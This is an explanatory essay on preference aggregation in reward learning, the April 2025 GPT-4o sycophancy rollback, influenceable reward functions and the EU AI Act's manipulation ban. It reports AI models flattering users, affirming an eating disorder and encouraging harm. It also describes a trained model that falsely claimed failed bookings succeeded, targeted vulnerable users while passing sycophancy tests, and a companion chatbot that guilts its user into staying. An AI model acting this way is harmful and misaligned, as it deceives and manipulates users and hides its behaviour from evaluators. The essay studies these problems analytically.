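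Even these sums rely on the comparability assumption that one person's unit of utility equals another's. The Bradley–Terry model sets this common unit by treating everyone as equally prone to error, so more consistent choices count as stronger preferences. A tired annotator who clicks carelessly produces the same data as one who hardly cares about the outcome, so her preferences get equally little weight.

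### Paraphrases and unanimous preferences

Language models produce the same answer in many wordings, so near-duplicates are common in the data and can shift the rewards even if annotators are indifferent between the wordings. Suppose Y beats X in 55% of comparisons, X beats Z in 90% and Y beats Z in 70%. X's average win rate is (0.45 + 0.90)/2 = 0.675, higher than Y's (0.55 + 0.70)/2 = 0.625. If we add three paraphrases of Y that tie with Y and each other and do as well as Y against X and Z, X's average falls to (4 × 0.45 + 0.90)/5 = 0.54, while each version of Y averages (0.55 + 3 × 0.50 + 0.70)/5 = 0.55. Y now ranks above X, although no annotator's preferences have changed.

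Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proved in 2025 that standard reward learning has this weakness, and they also found a correction. They weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it, so paraphrases split a weight between them. In the example, the four versions of Y would together count about as much as X, which restores X's lead. Their proof requires that similar responses have similar win rates. It also requires a measure of distance between responses, and choosing one involves a judgement about meaning, because a measure that only counted differing words would treat "You should sign the lease" and "You should not sign the lease" as nearly the same.

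A reward model can also fail because it has to score responses that nobody has compared. It can't store a separate reward for each one, so it calculates rewards from shared features, and correcting one response's reward changes others. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting it can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. This could not happen if each response's reward could be set independently, because the preferred response would always have the higher Borda score.

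Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example of the mechanism with only one annotator. To put numbers on it, say that she weights warmth at 0.5 and accuracy at 1, and compares these responses:

| Response | Warmth | Accuracy | Her utility | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

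The reward model also puts weights on warmth and accuracy, but the squares of its weights must add up to 1. The comparisons of a with b and of a with c involve large differences in warmth, so predicting them correctly and confidently reduces the loss most. The best fit puts a weight of about 0.998 on warmth and only about 0.06 on accuracy. As a result, the model ranks c below b, although the only annotator prefers c.

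With several annotators, the failure can occur without an explicit limit on the weights. If they disagree about most pairs, large weights raise the training loss whichever way they point, so the disagreement keeps the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can also occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable bounds on their weights. For linear rewards, they showed that changing the data can restore unanimity. Their proof of this assumes that comparisons point in all directions equally often and involve equally large differences. Ordinary data will not meet these conditions, though a developer could get closer to them by choosing which pairs to show.

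All of this shows that such reversals exist, but not how often they occur. Hundreds of annotators rarely agree completely anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy consider their result more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In that case, a response that is worse on every principle could still get the higher reward.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

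Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Whichever response the chatbot gives, a majority would prefer a different one. A reward function can't represent this cycle, because numbers always form an ordering. Here the Borda scores are 0.525 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.425 for C, so RLHF would favour B over A even though 65% of annotators prefer A.

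The best-known result on collective rankings is Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. He showed that no such rule meets all of the following conditions:

- If everybody prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
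- No one person's preferences always prevail.

Borda violates the middle condition, independence from other options. In the earlier example, deleting C reversed the order of A and B, although nobody's view of A and B had changed. A developer who fits one ranking to everybody's rankings has to give up one of the conditions, and a developer who uses RLHF gives up this one.

Arrow's theorem doesn't prove that aligning a chatbot with many people is impossible. It covers only rules that use rankings alone. Information about how strongly people feel, if it can be compared between them, allows rules that the theorem excludes. The theorem also requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, and it doesn't show how often the sets that cause problems occur. Finally, a chatbot only has to choose one response, which it can do randomly, rather than rank them all.

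Maximal lotteries take that last approach. A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability, chosen so that no other assignment would, on average, win a majority of comparisons against it. In the cycle above, the lottery gives A with probability 50%, B with 20% and C with 30%. Against B, for example, it gains 0.50 × 0.30 from A's 30-point margin and loses 0.30 × 0.50 from C's 50-point deficit, for a net of zero. If one response beats every rival, the lottery always picks it.

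Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model towards a maximal lottery. It replaces the reward model with a model of pairwise preferences, which sets the payoffs in a game. Two versions of the chatbot answer the same prompt, and each gets a higher payoff the more likely people are predicted to prefer its response. Training aims for the equilibrium, where neither version can raise its payoff by changing how it answers. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

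### The worst case

Gölz and colleagues compare these methods by their distortion, which is the highest average utility any chatbot could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people might get only a third of the average utility that was possible. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with her own utilities, and that the developer has unlimited data on a single prompt. The parameter β again measures how reliably people pick the better option.

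If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

A population with β = 6 and many responses shows why. About 22.6% of people value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every response then wins exactly half of its comparisons against every other, so the developer can't tell from the data which one is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.226, while each of the others has 0.077. A developer who has to guess will usually pick a different one and get about a third of the possible welfare.

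Nash learning achieves D exactly. Its lottery wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every permitted alternative, including the one with the highest welfare. Gölz and colleagues then replace the S-curve with straight lines above and below it, which turns a statement about win rates into one about welfare:

0 ≤ β × (L × welfare of the lottery − ℓ × best possible welfare)

Here L = 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β is its average slope between 0 and β. Rearranging shows that the best possible welfare is at most L/ℓ = D times the lottery's welfare.

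RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues showed that, without a penalty for drifting, its distortion is at most D², but at least roughly β when β is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) closed most of this gap by proving an upper bound of 2D for the Borda rule when voters produce noisy rankings of all the options. The survey by Halpern and colleagues, which appeared four months later, still gives the older D² bound, which remains correct and is smaller than 2D for β below about 3.8. The table uses whichever upper bound is smaller.

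| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning, and the limit for any method | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.15 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.01 | 6.03 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The guarantees get worse as annotators become more reliable. People make more random mistakes when they care less, so the mistakes carry information about how strong their preferences are. If everyone always clicks on the response they prefer, the clicks contain no information about how strongly they prefer it.

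With a penalty or limit on drifting from the original model, RLHF can do far worse. Consider three responses, a, b and c, in an example that fits a construction by Gölz and colleagues, again with β = 6. A majority of 98% values a at 1/6, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 2% value only b, at 1. Suppose c appears in the comparisons 100 times as often as a or b, perhaps because it is a polished human answer that annotators see next to everything else. Then the rewards for a and b depend mostly on how often each beats c. Response b wins 2.2% of those comparisons and a wins 1.7%, so b gets the higher reward. If the original model almost never produces c, and the limit on drifting keeps it that way, the realistic options are a and b. RLHF favors b, with an average utility of 0.02, over a, with 0.163. The better option has about eight times the utility, and in constructions like this that ratio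 grows exponentially with β.

The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the chatbot tends to produce. If developers sample the comparisons from the original model, Gölz and colleagues know of no exponential loss, though they haven't ruled one out. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under any limit on drifting and any mix of comparisons.

A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse result in some populations. In the earlier example, 51 annotators rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A. Suppose they always click on what they prefer, and that the 51 value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. Nash learning always gives A, with an average utility of 0.51. Because the spelling mistake tipped the vote, RLHF without a drift penalty gives B, with an average utility of 0.949, nearly twice as high.

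### Measured losses

These figures are upper bounds, and the values for real populations may be much lower. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) warn that universal guarantees can be too pessimistic, because they rule out methods that do well on realistic data, but can also be too optimistic if the population changes or people start to act strategically.

In the earlier example, 80% of the population gain from the new response and 20% lose heavily. With utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, β is 6. RLHF picks the new response, which has an average utility of 0.133, over the old one, which has 0.2, so people get two thirds of the possible welfare. The old response's average utility is 1.5 times the new one's, while the bound would allow it to be up to 6 times as high.

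Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss with real ratings. They took scores for four coffees from 3,369 people, treated the scores as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. They calculated the loss in each of six overlapping groups, one of which was the whole population, and recorded the largest loss. A second study used six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, two of them factually wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model, rated the answers while playing sixteen personas. In both studies the simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher, so the theoretical bound was infinite.

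| Method | Largest group loss, coffee | Largest group loss, answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Separate lotteries that depend on group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |

With β = 4, Nash learning's largest group loss was 1.27 for coffee and 1.32 for the answers, against a bound of 2.07 for the whole population. So the measured harm is modest. For coffee, Nash learning raised average welfare compared with choosing at random, but lowered it for several groups.

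The evidence is thin. Brodkey and colleagues picked the coffee groups after looking at part of the data, partly because those groups' tastes differed from the average. Personas played by one AI model may not disagree in the way people do. Using ratings as utilities also assumes that one person's 4 out of 5 means the same as another's. Brodkey and colleagues' main comparison leaves out RLHF, so it doesn't test the exponential losses that Gölz and colleagues proved for RLHF on constructed populations.

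Defenders of RLHF can point to its empirical success on tasks where annotators largely agree, which Halpern and colleagues grant. The theory supports this in at least one case. If everybody has the same favourite response, that response does at least as well as any other against every rival, so Borda ranks it first, however much people differ about the rest. Nika Haghtalab, who co-wrote the original paper on distortion, has since co-written a follow-up with the subtitle *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. Many requests to a chatbot probably have a shared favourite, such as working code or a correct date, but the café user's question doesn't.

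### Asking more, and combining it differently

Several of the failures come from asking each person too few questions. A new response has the same win rate in a population where everybody gains 0.345 from it as in one where 80% gain 1 and 20% lose 6. The developer could tell the two populations apart by asking each annotator about the same pair twice. In the uniform population, 34% would pick the new response both times (0.585 × 0.585). In the divided one, 43% would (0.8 × 0.731 × 0.731, plus almost nothing from the rest), because an annotator who picked it once probably belongs to the group that likes it.

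In practice people remember their first answer, so repeating a question adds little. The developer has to ask about different pairs and use a model of how the answers relate. As Halpern and colleagues report, two teams proved in 2026 that a developer can't tell from a single comparison per person which response a more egalitarian measure of welfare would favour. With two comparisons per person, the developer can recover the whole mix of preference types if utilities depend linearly on known features and some other conditions hold. In another team's model, asking people to pick the best of three responses has a similar effect.

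Asking each person more questions doesn't help if the developer then pools the answers. Gölz and colleagues proved that, even with many comparisons per person, D remains the limit for any method that doesn't give extra weight to a response that loses to every rival. RLHF and Nash learning are both such methods. To benefit from the second question, a developer has to track which answers came from the same person and use that information.

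Response times are easier to collect, because the interface can record them without asking anything more. People tend to decide faster when they feel strongly, and Federico Echenique and colleagues used this in 2026 to recover some of the information about intensity that is missing from clicks. But this adds another assumption, that response time reveals strength of preference. A slow click could mean that the options were close, that one of them took longer to read, or that the person was interrupted.

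A developer who knows something about individuals can give different people different answers. The method that did best with the coffee ratings keeps a lottery for each group and blends the lotteries for people who belong to several groups. Brodkey and colleagues proved that its distortion approaches 1 as the members of a group come closer to sharing a favourite response, given enough data and a drift limit that permits that response. Grouping people helps only if their groups reflect how their preferences differ. A developer who knows the café user's age and profession may still not know whether she wants to hear about the rent.

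*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a developer whose model must serve everybody estimate each person's preferences separately, then combine them by an explicit rule. The paper models utility as a weighted sum of features. Each possible chatbot has an "impact", the amount of each feature that its choices deliver, and a person's welfare is her weights multiplied by that impact. The developer can maximise average welfare subject to conditions such as a cap on the harm to any individual. In the population where 80% gain 1 and 20% lose 6, averaging the separate estimates would correctly reject the new response, and so would capping individual harm at 5.

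Counting how strongly people feel gives them a reason to exaggerate, as in assistance games with several people. If the 80% report a gain of 2 instead of 1, the reported average rises from −0.4 to +0.4 and the developer adopts the new response. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that letting a randomly chosen person decide removes the incentive to lie. But in this population, that person picks the new response 80% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.32 per person.

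## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: user approval as a measure of value

Paid annotators compare answers to other people's questions, but a chatbot company can also collect ratings from the users who asked them. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal when it trained an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

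### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April. Some users quickly noticed the change. One complained on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a darker example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT provided.

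By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with people and flattering them. The launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and decided to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

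The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to get approval will therefore do well on the test.

OpenAI established what it changed, what its tests showed and why it launched the update, but the idea that users' thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy is a plausible conjecture. The company first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later it listed several changes, including the new thumbs signal, better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may together have caused the shift by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and it had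 no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. In neither account did OpenAI report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation directly.

### What a thumbs-up stands for

The agent model behind the new signal is a person whose approval in the moment shows what is good for her. OpenAI never relied on this model alone, because it also trained ChatGPT to give answers that were correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, its published rules for ChatGPT. But the more weight training gives to users' clicks, the more it depends on three of the five assumptions being true.

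Revelation fails because people can only rate what they notice. The café user can see that an answer is warm, but not that it leaves out a warning about the rent. Stability fails if, a month later, she regrets tonight's click. Authority can fail even if her approval is sincere and lasting. For example, someone who really had an eating disorder might have welcomed those affirmations every day.

A liking for praise that users already had would be enough to explain what happened in April 2025, and OpenAI gave no evidence that the update changed anyone's tastes. But when a chatbot does change what its users like, it also changes how they will rate it later.

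### When the system can change its judge

In an assistance game the person's objective θ never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that restriction. Their θ is the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her judgement. At every step t the system takes an action a, and the probabilities of what follows are

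T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

where s is the state of the world. One action can therefore change both the world and the person. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so before a developer can add up the rewards, somebody has to decide which version of the person does the scoring. The initial version scores every step with θ₀, the current version scores each step with the θ of that moment, and the final version scores the whole history with the last θ.

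Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants most to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If his AI assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet and comes to hate it. If the encouragement stops, he gives up poetry and then wants to be a poet again. Suppose this goes on for three years. The ambitious Derek values each year of poetry at 10, the reluctant poet values it at −10, and both value a year without poetry at 0.

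| The assistant's plan | Scored by initial Derek | Scored by each year's Derek | Scored by final Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Encourage him for three years | **30** | −30 | −30 |
| Encourage him for two years, then stop | 20 | −20 | **20** |

Each way of scoring selects a different plan. The third plan, which looks odd at first, results from having Derek judge all three years at the end. If he is still writing poetry in the last year, he condemns all three, but if the assistant stops in time, he becomes ambitious again and looks back on two years of poetry with pride.

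All of these choices are open to objection. Scoring by initial preferences respects Derek's request, which he made knowing the downsides, but it keeps him miserable for the sake of a goal he no longer has. A therapy chatbot scored this way would hold a user to whatever unhealthy ways of thinking she had when the developer measured her preferences.

Scoring by current preferences spares Derek the misery, but he loses an ambition that he had put above his own happiness. In other cases, this scoring rewards manipulation. Another character, Bob, initially values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he has seen them, he values seeing more at 100. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30, while turning him into a conspiracy theorist scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

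Evaluating a system by people's final preferences is appealing because they can judge with hindsight, but the system can influence what those preferences become. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF similar to this approach, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have charmed or misled them.

They compared eight objectives, and each either encouraged influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would be at least as satisfied as if it had done nothing. In Derek's and Bob's cases, the rule allows the system only to do nothing. Making the system short-sighted doesn't always solve the problem either, since clickbait gets the next click and reduces trust only later. These are toy cases with known preferences, so they prove that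 each rule can go wrong but don't show how often it would.

### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested training for user approval on simulated users. Language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. The team trained the model to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

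Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement. In another setting, it had to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The team then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A test like OpenAI's A/B test, which measured aggregate clicks from a small number of users, would probably miss a pattern like this.

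The team built the experiment's simulated users to reward harm, so the results don't show how many real users would reward it. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly, but all the models tested are small and old by now. The experiment does show that this kind of training can produce manipulation even when nobody intends it.

### What flattery does to people, and whether they like it

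Studies have since measured how flattery affects real people's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong in a personal conflict. In 51% of cases on average, the models responded that the writer was not at fault.

They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict of this kind and an AI response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight rounds of chat. Participants were randomly assigned a model that endorsed their actions or one that didn't. In the live chats, flattery raised people's belief that they had been in the right by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, or 25%, and lowered their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship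 by 0.49 points, or 10%. The effects were larger in the reading experiment, with a 62% rise and a 28% fall. Yet in both experiments people rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

Participants also became less willing to make amends, which is the more worrying result, though the experiments measured intentions and not whether anybody apologised. In the live chats, no outsider judged who had been right, so some participants may have had good reason to become more confident.

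Flattery can also do harm by replacing something useful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that ordinary chats moved people who leaned either way towards the middle, compared with a control group, while chats with a more sycophantic model had no statistically detectable effect.

It is less clear that people want more flattery than they already get. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini one of four personas: an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, the model without extra instructions, a mild flatterer and a strong one. In the study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with the model, and another 198 got its feedback on emails they had written.

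In the policy discussions, people rated the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strong flatterer 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective persona (3.76) than with the ordinary model (4.41). But neither flatterer scored significantly better than the ordinary model. The choice of persona had no detectable effect on how often people changed their opinions or on the quality of the finished emails.

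The two studies suggest that frankness lowers users' approval more reliably than extra praise raises it, perhaps because ordinary chatbots are already agreeable. That would still be a problem for a developer trying to make a chatbot franker. With about 50 people per persona, Naveed and Fain could also have missed a small preference for flattery that training on millions of clicks would pick up.

### Slower ratings, tests and rules

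OpenAI's first promise was to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking users for a rating later helps when events have exposed the chatbot's mistake. A traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket because of that mistake will take back her thumbs-up. But a user may still be just as grateful a month after a chatbot persuaded her that a quarrel was all her sister's fault, because she never apologised and never heard the other side. A delayed rating scores the chatbot's answer by the user's final preferences, so it has the same problem as Derek's third plan. OpenAI announced the change as a plan and gave no results.

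The company also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let such problems block a release. That would close the most obvious gap, but one test won't do. These are some of Naveed and Fain's results, as percentages:

| Persona | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Responses that validate the user | Conflicts in which it cleared both sides | Feedback more positive when the user likes the work |
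|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9 | 50.1 | 19.4 | 65.2 |
| Ordinary | 59.6 | 78.4 | 24.6 | 94.7 |
| Mild flatterer | 44.7 | 94.3 | 40.7 | 91.6 |
| Strong flatterer | 8.7 | 94.3 | 62.7 | 90.4 |

The validation test can't distinguish the two flattering models, and the feedback test makes the ordinary model look worst. The test with both sides of a quarrel is the cleverest, because it works even if the tester doesn't know who was right. The model reads about the same quarrel separately from each party's point of view, and if it tells both that they did nothing wrong, it is probably siding with whoever is speaking.

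Targeted flattery is harder to detect. When Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy tests on the therapy model that had learned to exploit 2% of users, it scored no worse than before training. They also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

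Developers could also ask users whether a chatbot is flattering them, which a thumbs-up button does not record. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. This suggests that people can recognise flattery, at least when it is strong.

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update, so written rules did little by themselves. Instructions can work if the model receives them. Naveed and Fain's objective persona differed from the ordinary model only in its system prompt, and it gave far more correct answers under pressure, with nearly the same score on a general knowledge test. People also liked this persona least. A company that writes such a rule and keeps training on approval pushes the model in opposite directions, and the outcome depends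 on how the company weights the rule against approval.

### Who may overrule a thumbs-up

All these corrections let somebody other than the user decide what counts as a good answer. OpenAI accepted that role when it wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was ultimately its own responsibility. The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. The people in the A/B test had said what they liked, and a company that discounts their clicks on the grounds that it knows better could justify almost anything the same way. The rollback fits neither side's argument neatly, since OpenAI overruled the approval of some users while others were complaining loudly.

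Carroll and colleagues show why no formula can settle the matter. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she is tired. The numbers in her case are the same as in Bob's. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, but a rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Distinguishing them requires a judgement from outside the formula, like the one European lawmakers made when they set legal limits on manipulation. Even the judgement that the trainer should nudge Diana could be wrong, because she may have good reasons to want to be left alone.

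OpenAI also responded by giving users more control, through custom instructions and a choice of default personalities. This is less paternalistic than a single corrected default, but it doesn't remove the conflict within one person. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to forget that and order her fast food. A setting records what she wanted when she chose it, but the assistant still has to decide whether to let her change it when she is tempted.

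How serious the objection is depends partly on why people marked down the objective persona, which Naveed and Fain couldn't determine. The persona disagreed more, but its tone may also have been cooler. If people disliked only the tone, a developer could train a chatbot to give frank advice warmly and override almost no one's wishes. If they disliked the disagreement itself, every frank answer would go against somebody's wishes.

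The company has the strongest case for overruling users' approval when the pleasing answer is false. A traveller who hears that a failed booking succeeded hasn't exercised any autonomy, and telling her the truth serves her original aim. The same reasoning applies to part of the café user's plan, because whether the business can pay the rent is a question of fact. The company has much less reason to overrule her on how gently she wants to hear the answer, since that is a matter of taste.

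## The EU ban on manipulative AI: the person the law has in mind

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists the AI practices banned on the EU market. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation and Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerable people, even if users rate the system highly. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

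The Act leaves most of its key terms undefined. The fullest official reading is the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which appeared in February 2025 and does not bind the courts. Under either ban, a practice is illegal only if it meets every condition at once:

| Element | Manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a) | Vulnerability ban, Article 5(1)(b) |
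|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | Material distortion, as the aim or as the effect | The same |
| Decision-making | Appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | No such condition |
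| Counterfactual | A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Not stated separately |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

The manipulation ban assumes a model of a person who collects information, weighs it and decides. If a manipulative technique changes his decision, the law treats the one he would have made without it as his own. This assumes coherence and stability, because there has to be a fact about what he would have chosen. The law drops the assumption of revelation for manipulated choices, which it doesn't count as evidence of what he wants. It keeps authority within limits, since adults are still free to make foolish decisions if nobody has manipulated them into doing so.

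Because of the harm condition, the ban does not protect reasoning for its own sake. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The chatbot bypasses their reasoning, but the Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. An outside standard of what is good for people therefore partly determines which influence is legal.

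### A companion that discourages its user from leaving

Suppose a man who lives alone talks to a companion chatbot every evening. When he says he is going to bed, it replies that it feels abandoned whenever he leaves and asks whether he really has to go. He usually stays for another two hours. After a year, he sleeps badly and has stopped seeing his friends.

The company has put an AI system on the market, so the first condition holds. The technique isn't subliminal, because he can read the message. It may be deceptive, which the Commission reads as presenting false or misleading information in a way that undermines free choice. The Act separately requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. That notice makes deception less likely, but the Commission accepts that people can be deceived despite it.

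"Purposefully manipulative" fits better. The Commission applies the term to techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. A plea that plays on a lonely man's guilt as he is leaving seems to qualify. No human has to have intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission notes that a system can learn to manipulate because it can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, much as the therapy model did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The company can avoid the ban if the manipulation is merely incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent harm.

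Two extra hours a night is probably substantial enough to count as a material distortion. It is less clear that the plea impairs his ability to make an informed decision. The Commission says such a decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the person's own behaviour. The man knows that it is midnight, that he has work at seven and that he is talking to software. He may not know that the chatbot pleads because pleading keeps people in the app. But if a notice told him so and he stayed anyway, he would be just as tired even though his decision was fully informed.

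Recital 29, a passage in the Act's preamble that explains both bans, covers people like him. It extends the manipulation ban to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. Being unable to resist is a failure of will, but the article's wording is about information. The Commission connects the two by referring to "informed and autonomous decisions", although the article's own test does not use the word "autonomous".

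Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission judges it by factors including severity, duration, reversibility and how vulnerable the person is. One lost evening would not be enough, but a year of bad sleep and growing isolation might be. The guidelines describe two companion apps. One makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour, so it can fall under the ban. The other has human-like features that make users more engaged, but it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, so it stays legal. The two apps could look the same at launch. The provider isn't responsible for outside events it could not foresee, and here it would argue that the man was lonely before he installed the app.

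His loneliness does not bring him under the vulnerability ban, because the Commission explicitly excludes loneliness on the grounds that anybody can be lonely. Exploiting it can still breach the manipulation ban. If he were 15, or had a long-term mental illness that counted as a disability, the vulnerability ban could apply regardless of how well informed he was. Even temporary unemployment may count as a specific economic situation. But his susceptibility has to result from his age, disability or situation, so the ban would not protect a man who lost his job but is lonely for other reasons.

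### Would he have gone to bed otherwise?

Nobody can observe what the man would have done without the plea. The company could run an experiment in which half of its users see the plea and half don't. If 60% of those who see it stay, compared with 40% of those who don't, then the plea keeps some people in the app, but the experiment doesn't show whether this man was one of them.

If the plea never drives away anyone who would have stayed, then of every 60 people who stay after seeing it, 40 would have stayed anyway and 20, or one in three, stayed because of it. But some users may find the plea irritating and leave because of it. In the extreme case, it drives away all 40 people who would have stayed without it, and the 60 who do stay would all have left without it. The experiment gives the same percentages in both cases, so for any one user who stayed, the chance that the plea was the reason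 is between one in three and certainty.

The Commission lowers the standard of proof to make the ban workable. It asks for a plausible or reasonably likely causal link, and the effects need not have happened yet if the system is capable of producing them. An authority could therefore rely on the 20-point difference without proving anything about a particular user, though it would still need the company's data. The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but doesn't say in whose favour.

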